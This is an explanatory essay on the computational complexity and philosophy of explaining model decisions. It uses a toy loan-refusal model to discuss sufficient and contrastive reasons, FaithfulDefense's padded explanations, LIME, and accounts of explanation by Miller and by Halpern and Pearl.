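For linear classifiers, a computer can find a smallest reason by ranking the features. In the worst case for a proposed reason, the features outside it add nothing to the total. In the loan score, a refusal needs 4 points. Applicant A's top feature guarantees only 2, but the top two, low income and a previous default, guarantee 4, so A's smallest reason has two features. B's top feature, high debt, guarantees 4 points and is enough by itself.

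Barceló and colleagues conclude that their results broadly support the popular view. All four questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, and three are harder for networks than for linear classifiers. Trees are easier than linear classifiers on one question and harder on another, so neither is more interpretable overall. Linear classifiers and networks tie on counting partly because the weights can be very large. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the loan score, counting becomes feasible for linear classifiers but not for networks.

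Barceló and colleagues also use a finer measure of difficulty to compare networks of different depths. They show that for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, finding a small change to the input that alters the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6, provided a further unproven assumption about complexity classes holds.

The proposal replaces the human audience with a computer. The paper doesn't present it as the definitive notion of interpretability, and acknowledges that the ranking depends on which questions people choose. The ranking also compares whole types of model in the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every tree is easier to explain than every network. For example, the three-neuron network for the loan model has only 16 possible inputs, so a person can find its smallest reasons by hand.

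### A readable tree whose shortest reasons are hard to find

People can read every test in a decision tree, and the path to a decision is always a sufficient reason for it, because any input with the same test results along that path reaches the same leaf. Yet finding out whether a shorter reason exists is NP-complete, which is the most surprising result in the table.

For example, applicant B's path through the loan tree gives the reason {L, P} and never reaches the debt test, although B's smallest reason is {D}.

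A computer can quickly find a minimal reason in a tree by starting with all the features and going through them one at a time, removing each one if the rest are still sufficient. But the result depends on the order. If the computer removes debt first, it ends with {L, P}, and if it removes low income first, it ends with {D}. To be sure of getting the smallest reason, it might have to try many sets. With 100 features, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, and checking a million per second would take 200 days.

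Barceló and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth on all trees unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time solution. Their proof takes another NP-complete problem, finding a small set of points in a network that together connect to all the others, and converts it into a question about a tree and one of its inputs.

Approximate sufficient reasons are also hard to find. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers reasons that may be somewhat too long and sometimes wrong. For a tree with 1,000 features, one version of the problem is to distinguish between two cases. In the first, some set of at most 10 features gives the right output for at least two thirds of matching inputs. In the second, every set of fewer than 990 features gives the right output for less than one third of matching inputs. Kozachinskiy shows that,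 under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can make this kind of distinction for trees of every size.

These results are for the worst case, and the trees that companies use may be much easier. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, translated questions about trees, including the search for a smallest reason, into logical formulas and gave them to SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula can be true. This took on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. A lender with an ordinary tree can therefore probably find its shortest reasons with a solver, though not by reading the tree. Being able to read the tree helps the lender check a reason, but it does not guarantee a quick way to find the shortest one.

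### What the hardness results assume

Finding a smallest reason in a tree is NP-complete, which makes the problem hard only if P (another name for PTIME) differs from NP. If P equalled NP, every entry in the first three rows of the table would become PTIME, and most of the differences between the models would disappear. The comparison between trees and networks in the row about short reasons also depends on the assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

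Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and does not expect AI to settle it soon.

Researchers have often used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0 that is the same for all methods. AI models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. OpenAI's models found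 one independently.

This refutation doesn't affect the results about sufficient reasons. The hypothesis would have implied that P differs from NP, but P can differ from NP without it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm still grows roughly as 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), which is far from polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Kozachinskiy's assumption also still holds. It would fail only if a method could solve such formulas in a number of steps whose exponent grows like a power of log n, and the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows much faster.

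The new algorithm also doesn't help anyone find reasons in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it simply tries all the possibilities on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

### Why reasons for the whole model can be easier to find

A sufficient reason lists facts that were enough for a decision. Applicants may also want to know which facts would have to change to get a different one. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the output when only their values change. For A, low income is a contrastive reason by itself, and so is the previous default. B would have to change the debt and one of the other two features, so B's minimal contrastive reasons are {D, L} and {D, P}.

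A set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the other features can alter the output, that is, when the other features are not a contrastive reason. Every sufficient reason must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. In B's case, {D} and {L, P} each share a feature with both {D, L} and {D, P}.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats both kinds as versions of one problem: finding a small set of features S whose value v(S) is at least some threshold δ. For a local sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that a random input matching x on S gets the same output as x. Setting δ = 1 requires an exact reason, and a lower threshold allows errors. The global version averages this probability over all inputs x. In the loan model, this average is the probability that two random applicants with the same answers on S get the same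 decision.

Adding a feature to an error-tolerant reason can lower its local value, but averaging prevents this. For A, adding the debt answer to the income answer lowered the local value from 75% to 50%. The global value rises, because two random applicants with the same income answer get the same decision 56.25% of the time, and this increases to 87.5% if they also have the same debt answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global value in any model.

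Because of this, a simple procedure always finds a minimal reason in the global case. A computer starts with all the features and keeps removing the one that matters least until any further removal would take the value below δ. In the local case, the procedure can stop too early, because removing two features together may keep the value at or above δ even when removing either one alone would not. For decision trees, a computer can find a minimal global sufficient reason in polynomial time if the features are independent, but the corresponding local problem is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues find the same contrast for neural networks when they calculate the probabilities from a fixed dataset.

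Global and local reasons differ even more in difficulty when the goal is to find the smallest one. With a fixed set of data and independent features, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a global reason that is at most a constant factor longer than the smallest. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P equals NP, even if the data contain only one example.

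Explaining a whole model is easier than explaining one decision because global reasons are less specific. They list the features that usually determine the output, without giving their values or accounting for any particular applicant. The set {L, D} has a global value of 87.5%, but the model refuses only half of the applicants who match A on those two answers. As a reason for A's refusal, {L, D} would leave out the previous default, even though A would have got the loan without that default. If δ = 1, the only minimal global reason is {L, P, D}, which shows only that short employment never matters.

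### A short rule without short reasons, and the reverse

A model with a short description may still lack short reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender asks n yes/no questions and refuses anyone who answers "yes" to an odd number of them. This rule, called parity, takes one sentence to describe, but changing any one answer changes the decision. Every sufficient reason must therefore include all n answers. Allowing errors barely helps, because if a reason leaves out even one answer, exactly half of the possible applicants who match it get the opposite decision.

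Applicants could still understand the decision if the lender wrote, "You answered 'yes' seven times, and seven is an odd number." This explanation is short because it uses the number of "yes" answers, which is not one of the model's features. If it were, that one feature would be a sufficient reason for every applicant's decision. The length of a sufficient reason therefore depends on both the model and the features the researcher starts with.

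Short reasons don't guarantee a short description of the model either. Suppose a lender collects 1,000 yes/no answers but uses only 20 of them. For each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of those 20, the lender tosses a coin once to decide whether to refuse, and records the result in a table. An applicant's 20 answers always settle the decision, so no reason needs more than 20 of the 1,000 answers. Most applicants have a reason with only 17, because the other three happen to make no difference.

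Writing out the table takes about a million bits, one for each coin toss, plus about 138 more to specify which 20 features it uses. The earlier count of short programs showed that almost no random table has a noticeably shorter description. A million applicants could each receive a true reason that cites at most 2% of their answers without anyone having a short account of the model.

### From short reasons to a tree

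However, a classical theorem of complexity theory links short reasons to the form of the whole model. If every input has a sufficient reason with at most k features, then some decision tree of depth at most k² always gives the same output as the model.

The proof shows how to build the tree. Every reason for refusal must conflict with every reason for approval on at least one feature. Otherwise someone could match both, and the model would have to refuse and approve the same person. The tree starts with any reason for refusal, tests all its features (at most k), and refuses applicants who match. For the others, it repeats this with another reason for refusal that fits the answers so far, testing only that reason's remaining features. If no reason for refusal fits the answers, it approves the applicant.

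Each round also tests at least one new feature from every reason for approval that still fits the earlier answers. Any such reason conflicts with the round's reason for refusal on some feature, and the tree can't have tested that feature already, because both reasons fit the earlier answers. Each reason for approval has at most k features, so after k rounds the tree has tested all the features of any that still fit. It approves the applicant if at least one still fits and refuses otherwise. This takes at most k rounds of k tests, or k² tests in total.

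In the loan model, every decision has a reason with at most two features, so by the theorem a tree of depth at most four can represent the model. The longest path in the loan tree has only three tests.

With k = 5, the depth limit is 25, and a tree that deep can have 2^25 = 33,554,432 leaves. At five seconds per test, reading the full tree would take more than five years. Many models with short reasons have much smaller trees, but even some simple rules need trees that are too big to read. Suppose a lender asks 25 questions in five groups of five and refuses anyone who answers "yes" to a whole group. Every refusal has a five-feature reason, the five "yes" answers in that group. Every approval also has a five-feature reason, one "no" from each group.

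Any tree for this rule needs at least 3,125 leaves, because there are 5^5 = 3,125 kinds of applicant with exactly one "no" in each group, and each kind needs its own leaf. If two of them shared a leaf, the tree would have tested neither applicant's "no" in at least one group, so it couldn't rule out that someone with the same tested answers had said "yes" to that whole group. A tree that goes through the groups in order has 3,906 leaves. The rule fits in a sentence and every decision has a five-part reason, but few people could understand the tree that the theorem provides.

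Blanc and colleagues use a related theorem by Smyth to find reasons without building the tree. Their algorithm needs only the model's outputs on inputs it chooses. For a given applicant, it works out which feature the tree would test first, follows the branch that matches the applicant, works out the next test, and continues until it reaches a leaf. The features on this path are the proposed reason, which the algorithm then checks on random inputs. Because it follows only one path, its running time depends on the tree's depth, which can be much smaller than the number of leaves.

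For most inputs, the algorithm finds an error-tolerant reason whose length is limited by the average size of the model's smallest exact reasons, regardless of how many features the model has. In the loan model this average is 1.5, because the eight kinds of applicant with high debt need one feature and the other eight need two. The guarantee doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the algorithm doesn't have to find the smallest reason for any given input and may fail on some inputs, which might include applicants with unusual cases.

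### Objections to sufficient reasons

According to Bassan and colleagues, earlier experiments found that sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's outputs more than scores for each feature's contribution did. But a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that everyone with a previous default also had a low income. A default would then be enough for a refusal among all real applicants. A's default alone would still not be a sufficient reason, because the model would approve an imaginary applicant with a default, a higher income and no high debt. A's reason would therefore have to include more features than are needed for real applicants.

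The problem is worse for images. To test whether some pixels are sufficient, a program may keep them and fill in the rest from elsewhere, producing a picture unlike anything in the training data. Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) that the network's response to such a picture can be misleading about whether the pixels are sufficient. They distinguish three ways of treating the remaining features: setting them to a fixed baseline, drawing them at random from a chosen distribution, or allowing any values close to the original ones. The same pixels may be sufficient in one sense but not another, so anyone claiming sufficiency has to specify which sense they mean.

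Their solution is to train a network to produce a reason along with its output. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the proposed reason replaced. It is penalised if the output changes, and also for giving long reasons. This exposes the network to the strange mixed inputs and avoids a slow search afterwards. In their tests on images and text, the networks gave short reasons much faster than post-hoc methods and remained about as accurate at the original task. However, the penalties encourage sufficient reasons without guaranteeing them, so people still have to check them.

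Another objection is that a decision can have too many reasons. B has two, and a lender who mentions only the debt is telling the truth, but B won't learn that a low income and a previous default would lead to a refusal anyway. If a lender refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 problems, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 smallest reasons, because any ten of the problems will do. These are all equally short, so choosing the shortest reason doesn't settle which one to give. Arenas and colleagues designed their query language partly so that users can state which reasons they prefer, such as those that include a feature they care about, but the lender and the applicant may prefer different ones.

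A reason can be short and exact but consist of features that mean nothing to people. Arenas and colleagues trained decision trees with 500 leaves to recognise handwritten digits from black and white pixels. For one image of a 1, their program found a smallest sufficient reason, a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer whatever the rest of the image looks like. They suggest that the tree had learned to detect a slanted stripe of white pixels surrounded by black ones. The stripe is their interpretation, since the reason only lists the positions and colours of pixels. In another example, adding a single white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification, which shows how far the tree's categories can be from a person's.

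## A credit model that gives true reasons but keeps its rules secret

A sufficient reason for refusing a loan stays true if the lender adds facts that made no difference to the decision. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, use this to help keep a lender's rules secret. They want lenders to use short, readable rules and give every refused applicant a true reason, without letting competitors work out the rules from those reasons.

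Rudin noted in 2018 that outsiders can easily reconstruct a secret model if it is very simple, which encourages companies to make their models complicated. She proposed mostly policy solutions. For example, a government could forbid black boxes for important decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and funders could pay developers a lump sum to release such models to the public. Zhong and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that lenders will keep their models secret. They argue that lenders who can't protect a readable model may go on using black boxes with unfaithful explanations. Other researchers have similar aims. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), for instance, presents a way to explain AI decisions to non-experts without revealing sensitive data or details of the model.

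### Readable to the lender, secret from everyone else

Zhong and colleagues call a model interpretable if its explanations are completely faithful and people could use it for high-stakes decisions. They call it not transparent if outsiders can't see the whole model or closely approximate it after only a few queries. Here, a query is a submitted application. The lender's own staff can read every rule.

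In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning. A short rule on a lender's private server is opaque only because of secrecy. Kimi K3 is opaque for different reasons, since anyone can download its weights.

This secrecy is a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough queries could copy a model from its decisions alone, so they aim to slow the copying. They couldn't protect the four-feature loan model, because an outsider could submit all 16 possible applications.

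### Adding true conditions to a true reason

Their method, FaithfulDefense, works on decision sets. A decision set is a list of rules, and the model refuses anyone who satisfies at least one of them. The loan model has two rules, "low income and previous default" (L and P) and "high debt" (D). An explanation e, which is a set of conditions, is faithful for an applicant if

f_r ⊆ e,

where f_r is a rule that the applicant satisfies. In words, the explanation has to contain a whole rule, but it may contain other conditions too. Applicant A satisfies only the rule {L, P}, so "L, P and S" is faithful and "L and S" is not. As written, the definition doesn't require the extra conditions to be true of the applicant, but FaithfulDefense adds only true ones.

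The lender could give A any of these reasons:

| Reason | Possible applicants it covers, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Low income and previous default | 4 |
| Low income, previous default and short employment | 2 |
| Low income, previous default and no high debt | 2 |
| All four of A's answers | 1 |

The third reason sounds absurd, because having no high debt counts in A's favour. It still meets the definition, and the method might well choose it. FaithfulDefense looks for the extra conditions that leave the fewest people in the lender's data matching the reason:

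minimise supp(f_r ∪ e_add) subject to |e_add| ≤ l

Here e_add is the set of extra conditions, l is the maximum number of extra conditions allowed, and supp (support) is the number of people in the data who match every condition. Suppose 100 people in the lender's records have both a low income and a previous default, and the lender allows one extra condition. Adding "short employment" leaves 60 of them and adding "no high debt" leaves 30, so the method picks "no high debt."

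Minimising the number of people who remain means maximising the number excluded. With several extra conditions, this is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy version of FaithfulDefense repeatedly adds whichever condition excludes the most remaining people. It excludes at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many people as the best choice would, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the best choice excluded 90 of the 100 people, the greedy version would exclude at least 57. In tests, it usually took less than a tenth of a second. Two other versions use a solver to look for the best choice. When the search doesn't use all the extra conditions allowed, the greedy version and one of the solver versions fill the remaining places with random true facts about the applicant.

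FaithfulDefense also reuses old reasons where it can, because repeating one reveals nothing new about the rules. Suppose A has already received "low income, previous default and short employment." A later applicant with those three problems and high debt would get the same reason, which doesn't mention debt, even though debt alone was enough for a refusal. The reason people receive can therefore depend on who applied before them. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal.

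### How much the reasons gave away

An outsider who can submit many applications can collect the decisions and use them to train a copy of the model. Reasons make this easier because each one reveals the decision for every applicant who matches it. From "low income and previous default", the outsider learns the decision for four kinds of applicant, compared with two from the padded version.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three public credit datasets. The largest, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 10,459 people and 23 features. The German credit dataset has 1,000 people and 20 features, and a loan dataset from the website Kaggle has 480 people and 11 features. The researchers trained a decision set on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The decision sets were right about 71%, 76% and 84% of the time, close to the accuracy of two more complicated kinds of model,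 so a lender with similar data would lose little accuracy by using readable rules.

A simulated outsider then submitted up to 2,000 applications to each model, chosen in one of three ways. The researchers compared FaithfulDefense with showing the applicant's rule unchanged, adding random true conditions to it, giving no explanation, and using LIME, an older explanation method. In 2018, Rudin had suggested showing the unchanged rule for a lender with hundreds of rules, since a single rule is enough to justify a refusal.

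The researchers measured how much the reasons revealed by the share of refused people in the test data who matched at least one reason. This share was lower with FaithfulDefense than with unchanged or randomly padded rules, on all three datasets and for all three ways of choosing applications. The paper plots these shares but does not list them, so the benefit is hard to quantify. The comparison also partly measures what FaithfulDefense is designed to do, since it picks conditions that few people in the lender's data match.

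A more direct test is how often the outsider's copy agrees with the lender's model. On the FICO and German data, copies made with FaithfulDefense's reasons usually agreed with the model less often than copies made with unchanged or randomly padded rules, even after 2,000 applications. Sometimes they did about as poorly as copies made with no reasons. FaithfulDefense's advantage was less clear on the small Kaggle dataset. These results support the claim that padding slows copying, at least for outsiders who behave like the simulated ones.

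### LIME and its false positives

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output of any model without looking inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and it has become one of the most widely used explanation methods. LIME makes many altered versions of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The simple model g is usually a weighted sum of a few features, chosen to make this total small:

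Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input.

We can do a simplified version by hand for Applicant A, using only A's application and the four that differ from it in one answer. The lender refuses A, and would still do so if A had high debt or longer employment. It would approve A if A had a higher income or no default. If 1 stands for refusal and 0 for approval, the formula L + P − 1 matches all five results, where L and P are each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no." The formula gives no weight to short employment or high debt. It gives −1 for somebody whose only problem is high debt, but the lender refuses that person.

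The formula is accurate near A and wrong further away. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for this kind of local fidelity. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIME's simple model may not match the original even near the input, and that running LIME again can produce a different explanation.

Zhong and colleagues want a reason for refusal to fit only people the model refuses. To test this, they used the explanations alone to predict refusals and measured the false positive rate, the share of approved people they wrongly predicted would be refused. If A's only reason were "low income," it would match two of the six kinds of applicant whom the loan model approves, a false positive rate of 33%. LIME's rates were 19.78% on the FICO data, 15.71% on the German data and 3.33% on the Kaggle data. FaithfulDefense, the unchanged rules and the randomly padded rules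 all had rates of 0.

The zeros follow from the definition. If an explanation contains a whole rule, everyone who matches the explanation also satisfies the rule, so the model must refuse them. Random padding passes as easily as careful padding, so the test can't show whether a reason is useful. The test also requires more than LIME guarantees, and Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" its explanations into the comparison. The Kaggle test set has only about 96 people, so 3.33% is at most three of them. Still, a refused applicant could easily read a LIME explanation as a general rule, and the FICO and German results show that this would often be a mistake.

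In the hand-worked example, though, LIME gives A a useful fact that the padded reason hides, namely that short employment made no difference.

### The defence that the lender could have written the rule differently

Zhong and colleagues count "low income, previous default and short employment" as faithful even though the lender's rule doesn't mention employment. They argue that the lender could replace the rule "L and P" with two rules, "L, P and S" and "L, P and not S." The new decision set would refuse exactly the same people, and A's padded reason would be one of its rules. To them, giving a padded reason is the same as rewriting the model this way and then showing the applicant a rule from it.

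The two decision sets always agree, but the second new rule applies to a neighbour of A's who differs only in having had the same job for 20 years. The lender could cite short employment as a reason for refusing A and long employment as a reason for refusing the neighbour, and both reasons would count as faithful.

A lender could go further and write one rule for each of the ten kinds of applicant the model refuses. Every reason would then repeat the applicant's own four answers. Zhong and colleagues mention this extreme, with the example "people with exactly your credit history all had their loan applications denied." Their limit on the number of extra conditions prevents such reasons for models with many features, but the definition of faithfulness allows them.

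Under this defence, an explanation is in effect faithful if it matches the model's outputs. Any sufficient reason for a refusal could be a rule in some equivalent decision set, because adding it wouldn't change any decision. By Rudin's stricter standard, which requires an explanation to use the same features as the model, a lender that applies the rule "(L and P) or D" can't faithfully cite employment. A lender that uses the points score has a better case for citing it, since the score adds a point for short employment.

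US rules on credit refusals draw a similar line. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the notices lenders must send, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored in the system." A made-up employment condition seems to fail this test if the lender uses the rule. It might pass if the lender uses the points score, but lenders must also disclose the principal reasons, and a factor that never affects the outcome seems unlikely to be one.

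In other ways the commentary requires less than Zhong and colleagues suggest. They write that the law requires explanations to reveal the reasoning process the model actually used, but the commentary says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. FaithfulDefense can easily exceed four, since the main experiments allowed three conditions to be added to the original rule. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2022 CFPB announcement about lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular on that subject as withdrawn in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on it.

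### What Applicant A can do with the padded reason

The padded reason does help A check for errors. It contains every fact the lender's rule relied on, so if the lender has wrongly recorded a default, A will see it and can complain. But A might also waste time disputing a mistake about employment that didn't affect the decision.

Using the reason to plan a new application is harder. Strictly, it means only that the lender refuses everyone with all three problems, and someone with two of them might still be refused. But most people would think that each problem contributed, so A could stay in the same job for years, apply again and get another refusal. Zhong and colleagues list improving one's situation among the benefits of their explanations, yet they write in an appendix that FaithfulDefense isn't meant to show people how to get a different result, because that would reveal which features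 the model uses. They didn't test the reasons on real applicants, so nobody knows how often people would be misled.

Henry Kyburg and other philosophers of science used an example about table salt to raise this problem for the deductive account of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues start from. Someone casts a spell on a spoonful of salt, puts it in water, and explains that it dissolved because all hexed salt dissolves in water. The statement is true and the result follows from it, but the spell played no part. A's short employment likewise made no difference to the outcome. The padded reason is still a good explanation if deduction is enough, but not if an explanation may include only what made a difference.

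Padding also makes the lender's claims harder to check. A single approved applicant who matches a reason proves it false, but FaithfulDefense deliberately chooses reasons that few people match. Rudin's earlier paper with five colleagues, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), instead looks for reasons that cover many people. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes an example from a related method of hers, in which all 594 people with two particular credit features received the same prediction, and argues that such broad reasons help users trust an explanation.

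Secrecy can also hide errors in a company's account of its own model. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed the arrest-prediction tool COMPAS and found that its scores didn't seem to depend on age in the way its documentation described. They argued that being able to check the calculation is itself a form of fairness. An applicant who receives only the credit model's reasons can check the inputs but not the rule applied to them.

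### Where interpretability without transparency holds

Under Zhong and colleagues' definitions, the model is interpretable but not transparent, because the lender can read it and outsiders need many applications to copy it. The same is true if transparency means disclosure. But in both cases the model is interpretable to the lender and not transparent to outsiders, which is true of any readable rule that is kept secret.

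Interpretability and transparency are harder to separate for a single audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the two words for the same property, so a model can't have one without the other. In 2018 Rudin counted a model as a black box if it was too complicated or proprietary, and wrote that COMPAS would be interpretable if it were not proprietary. A secret loan rule is therefore a black box by her 2018 definition, although it can be interpretable by the one in the 2025 paper.

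Under the definition of inherent interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a model could be interpretable without being completely transparent, even to a developer with full access. The definition covers specified questions about which labelled internal variables contributed to an output, and explicitly doesn't require people to understand the entire model.

The lender can also explain Applicant A's refusal without revealing all its rules. "You have a low income and a previous default" lets A understand the refusal without revealing that high debt would also lead to one. Lipton's broad sense of interpretability includes useful explanations, so in that sense A has interpretability without transparency. The lender doesn't need to pad the explanation with irrelevant facts. Adding short employment would make its rules harder to copy, but A would no longer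 know which of the three facts mattered.

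## Explaining a loan refusal to the person refused

The padded reason was true of Applicant A, but it answered A's question poorly. Philosophers of science have long treated explanations as answers. Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation differs from a proposition or an argument because it answers a why-question. The same statement can therefore be an explanation in reply to one question but not to another. This suggests defining an AI model as explainable to a person if somebody can correctly answer that person's question about a decision.

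Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other. Perhaps the most important finding was that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unsaid. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that too.

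Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two and fit the explanation to what they think the other person believes. Miller therefore doesn't count a full trace of a model's calculation as an explanation for a layperson, even if it lists every cause correctly. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" for the same property, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

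### What the applicant compares the refusal with

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who defined simulatability) proposed the Difference Condition, a rule for answering contrastive questions. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, people should cite a causal difference between the two cases and leave out what the cases have in common. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds a formal theory on this rule.

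Miller's example is a program that identifies small animals from a simple table. In the table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. To explain why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly," a person can cite the stinger and the wings, but not the legs, since both animals have six. Even someone who knew only the number of wings could give a satisfactory answer.

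Some philosophers deny that contrastive questions are special. In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, part of a 1980s debate, Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that answering the second question takes a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, whereas someone who asks the first usually wants much less.

Contrasting refusal with approval is less useful because the loan model has only those two outcomes. Peter Lipton thought that asking "Why P rather than not P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P, and "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is a question of this kind. Applicants can narrow it by asking why they were refused when someone else was approved. Miller calls such questions congruent because both events happened, but in different cases.

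Suppose two of A's neighbours got loans, and A asks why each of them was accepted when A was refused. Neither neighbour has high debt. The first has a low income, as A does, but has never defaulted, so the answer is A's previous default. The second has defaulted, as A has, but has a higher income, so the answer is A's low income. Both answers are correct, but swapping them would make no sense, because each would then cite something A and that neighbour have in common. If the first neighbour has also had the same job for 20 years, the answer should leave out this difference in employment, because it didn't cause the refusal.

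A might also ask why the lender refused this year after approving the same application last year. If nothing about A has changed, the lender's rule must have changed. Miller's theory covers this case by comparing two models as well as two inputs, and the explanation is then the change in the rule.

An older test by the philosopher Hesslow, which Miller also describes, separates A's case from B's. A cause explains why a person differs from a comparison group if the people in the group would have had the same outcome with the cause, and the person would not have had that outcome without it. A's previous default passes both parts of the test when A is compared with low-income applicants who got loans. It fails the first part when A is compared with everyone who got a loan, because the lender approves people with a default if they have a higher income and no high debt.

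Applicant B has high debt as well as a previous default. The debt passes the first part of the test for any comparison group, because the lender refuses everyone with high debt. It fails the second part, because the lender would have refused B even without it. Taken together, the debt and the default pass both parts.

### What the applicant already knows

A good answer also leaves out what the person already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate this with a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who doesn't know about his job needs to hear about it, while someone who knows about the job but not that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about that link.

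Halpern and Pearl turn this into a definition. Let K be the set of situations that a person considers possible. A set of facts X = x explains an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The outcome occurs in every situation in K, so the person takes it as established.
- **EX2.** In every situation in K where X = x is true, X = x is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
- **EX3.** No smaller set of these facts meets EX2.
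- **EX4.** X = x is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other, so the person didn't already know it.

Roughly, X = x is a "sufficient cause" here if it is true and changing it, perhaps along with some other facts, would prevent the outcome. This is not the same as a sufficient reason. Halpern and Pearl allow for changes to other facts because of cases like that of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match is enough to burn it down. Removing one match would not prevent the fire, but each match is still a cause because removing it would have prevented the fire if the other arsonist had stayed at home. B's high debt is like one match, and the low income and default together are like the other. "High debt caused the refusal" is therefore true of B, even though B would have been refused without the debt too.

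Miller uses Halpern's later version of the definition, which requires the other facts to keep their actual values. Under this version, B's debt is only part of a cause. The two full causes are high debt with low income and high debt with the previous default, and these are also B's minimal contrastive reasons. B can learn what contributed to the refusal from the earlier version, but needs the later one to learn what would have had to be different.

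Suppose a clerk knows the lender's rule, and knows that A has a low income and was refused, but hasn't read the rest of the file. For all the clerk knows, A has a previous default, high debt or both, and A's employment is short or long, which makes six possible situations. "A has a previous default" meets all four conditions. "A has a low income" fails EX4, because the clerk already knows it. "A has high debt" is false but also meets all four, because the conditions refer only to what the clerk considers possible. Halpern and Pearl's basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true, but they say this requirement is easy to add.

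Miller extends the definition to contrastive questions by pairing the actual values with values that would have led to the foil. The two halves must have no values in common, contain nothing unnecessary and give the person new information. If the program labels a spider with seven legs "unknown" rather than "spider," the pair is seven legs and eight legs. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) shows that this is equivalent to taking part of an ordinary explanation and adding the values that would have to differ. That makes the theory simpler, but a contrastive explanation is then only as good as the definition of ordinary explanation it relies on. For B, the choice between Halpern's two versions already changes what counts as a full cause.

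Applicants usually know their own income and debts but not the lender's rule, which is the opposite of the clerk's position. If A also knew the rule, A could work out the refusal alone, so under EX4 there would be nothing left to explain. For a real applicant, then, K must contain different possible models. Halpern and Pearl allow for this in a more general definition, where an explanation can include a statement about the model along with facts about the case.

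Suppose A thinks the lender's rule is either "(L and P) or D," which is the real one, or "(L and S) or D," which has short employment in place of the previous default. Both rules lead to a refusal. Under the second rule, A could stay in the same job for a while, apply again and get the loan, but under the real rule waiting won't help. The explanation "You have a low income and a previous default" repeats two facts that A knew, and it helps only because A can infer from it which rule the lender uses. The lender could be more direct and write, "We refuse anyone who has both a low income and a previous default."

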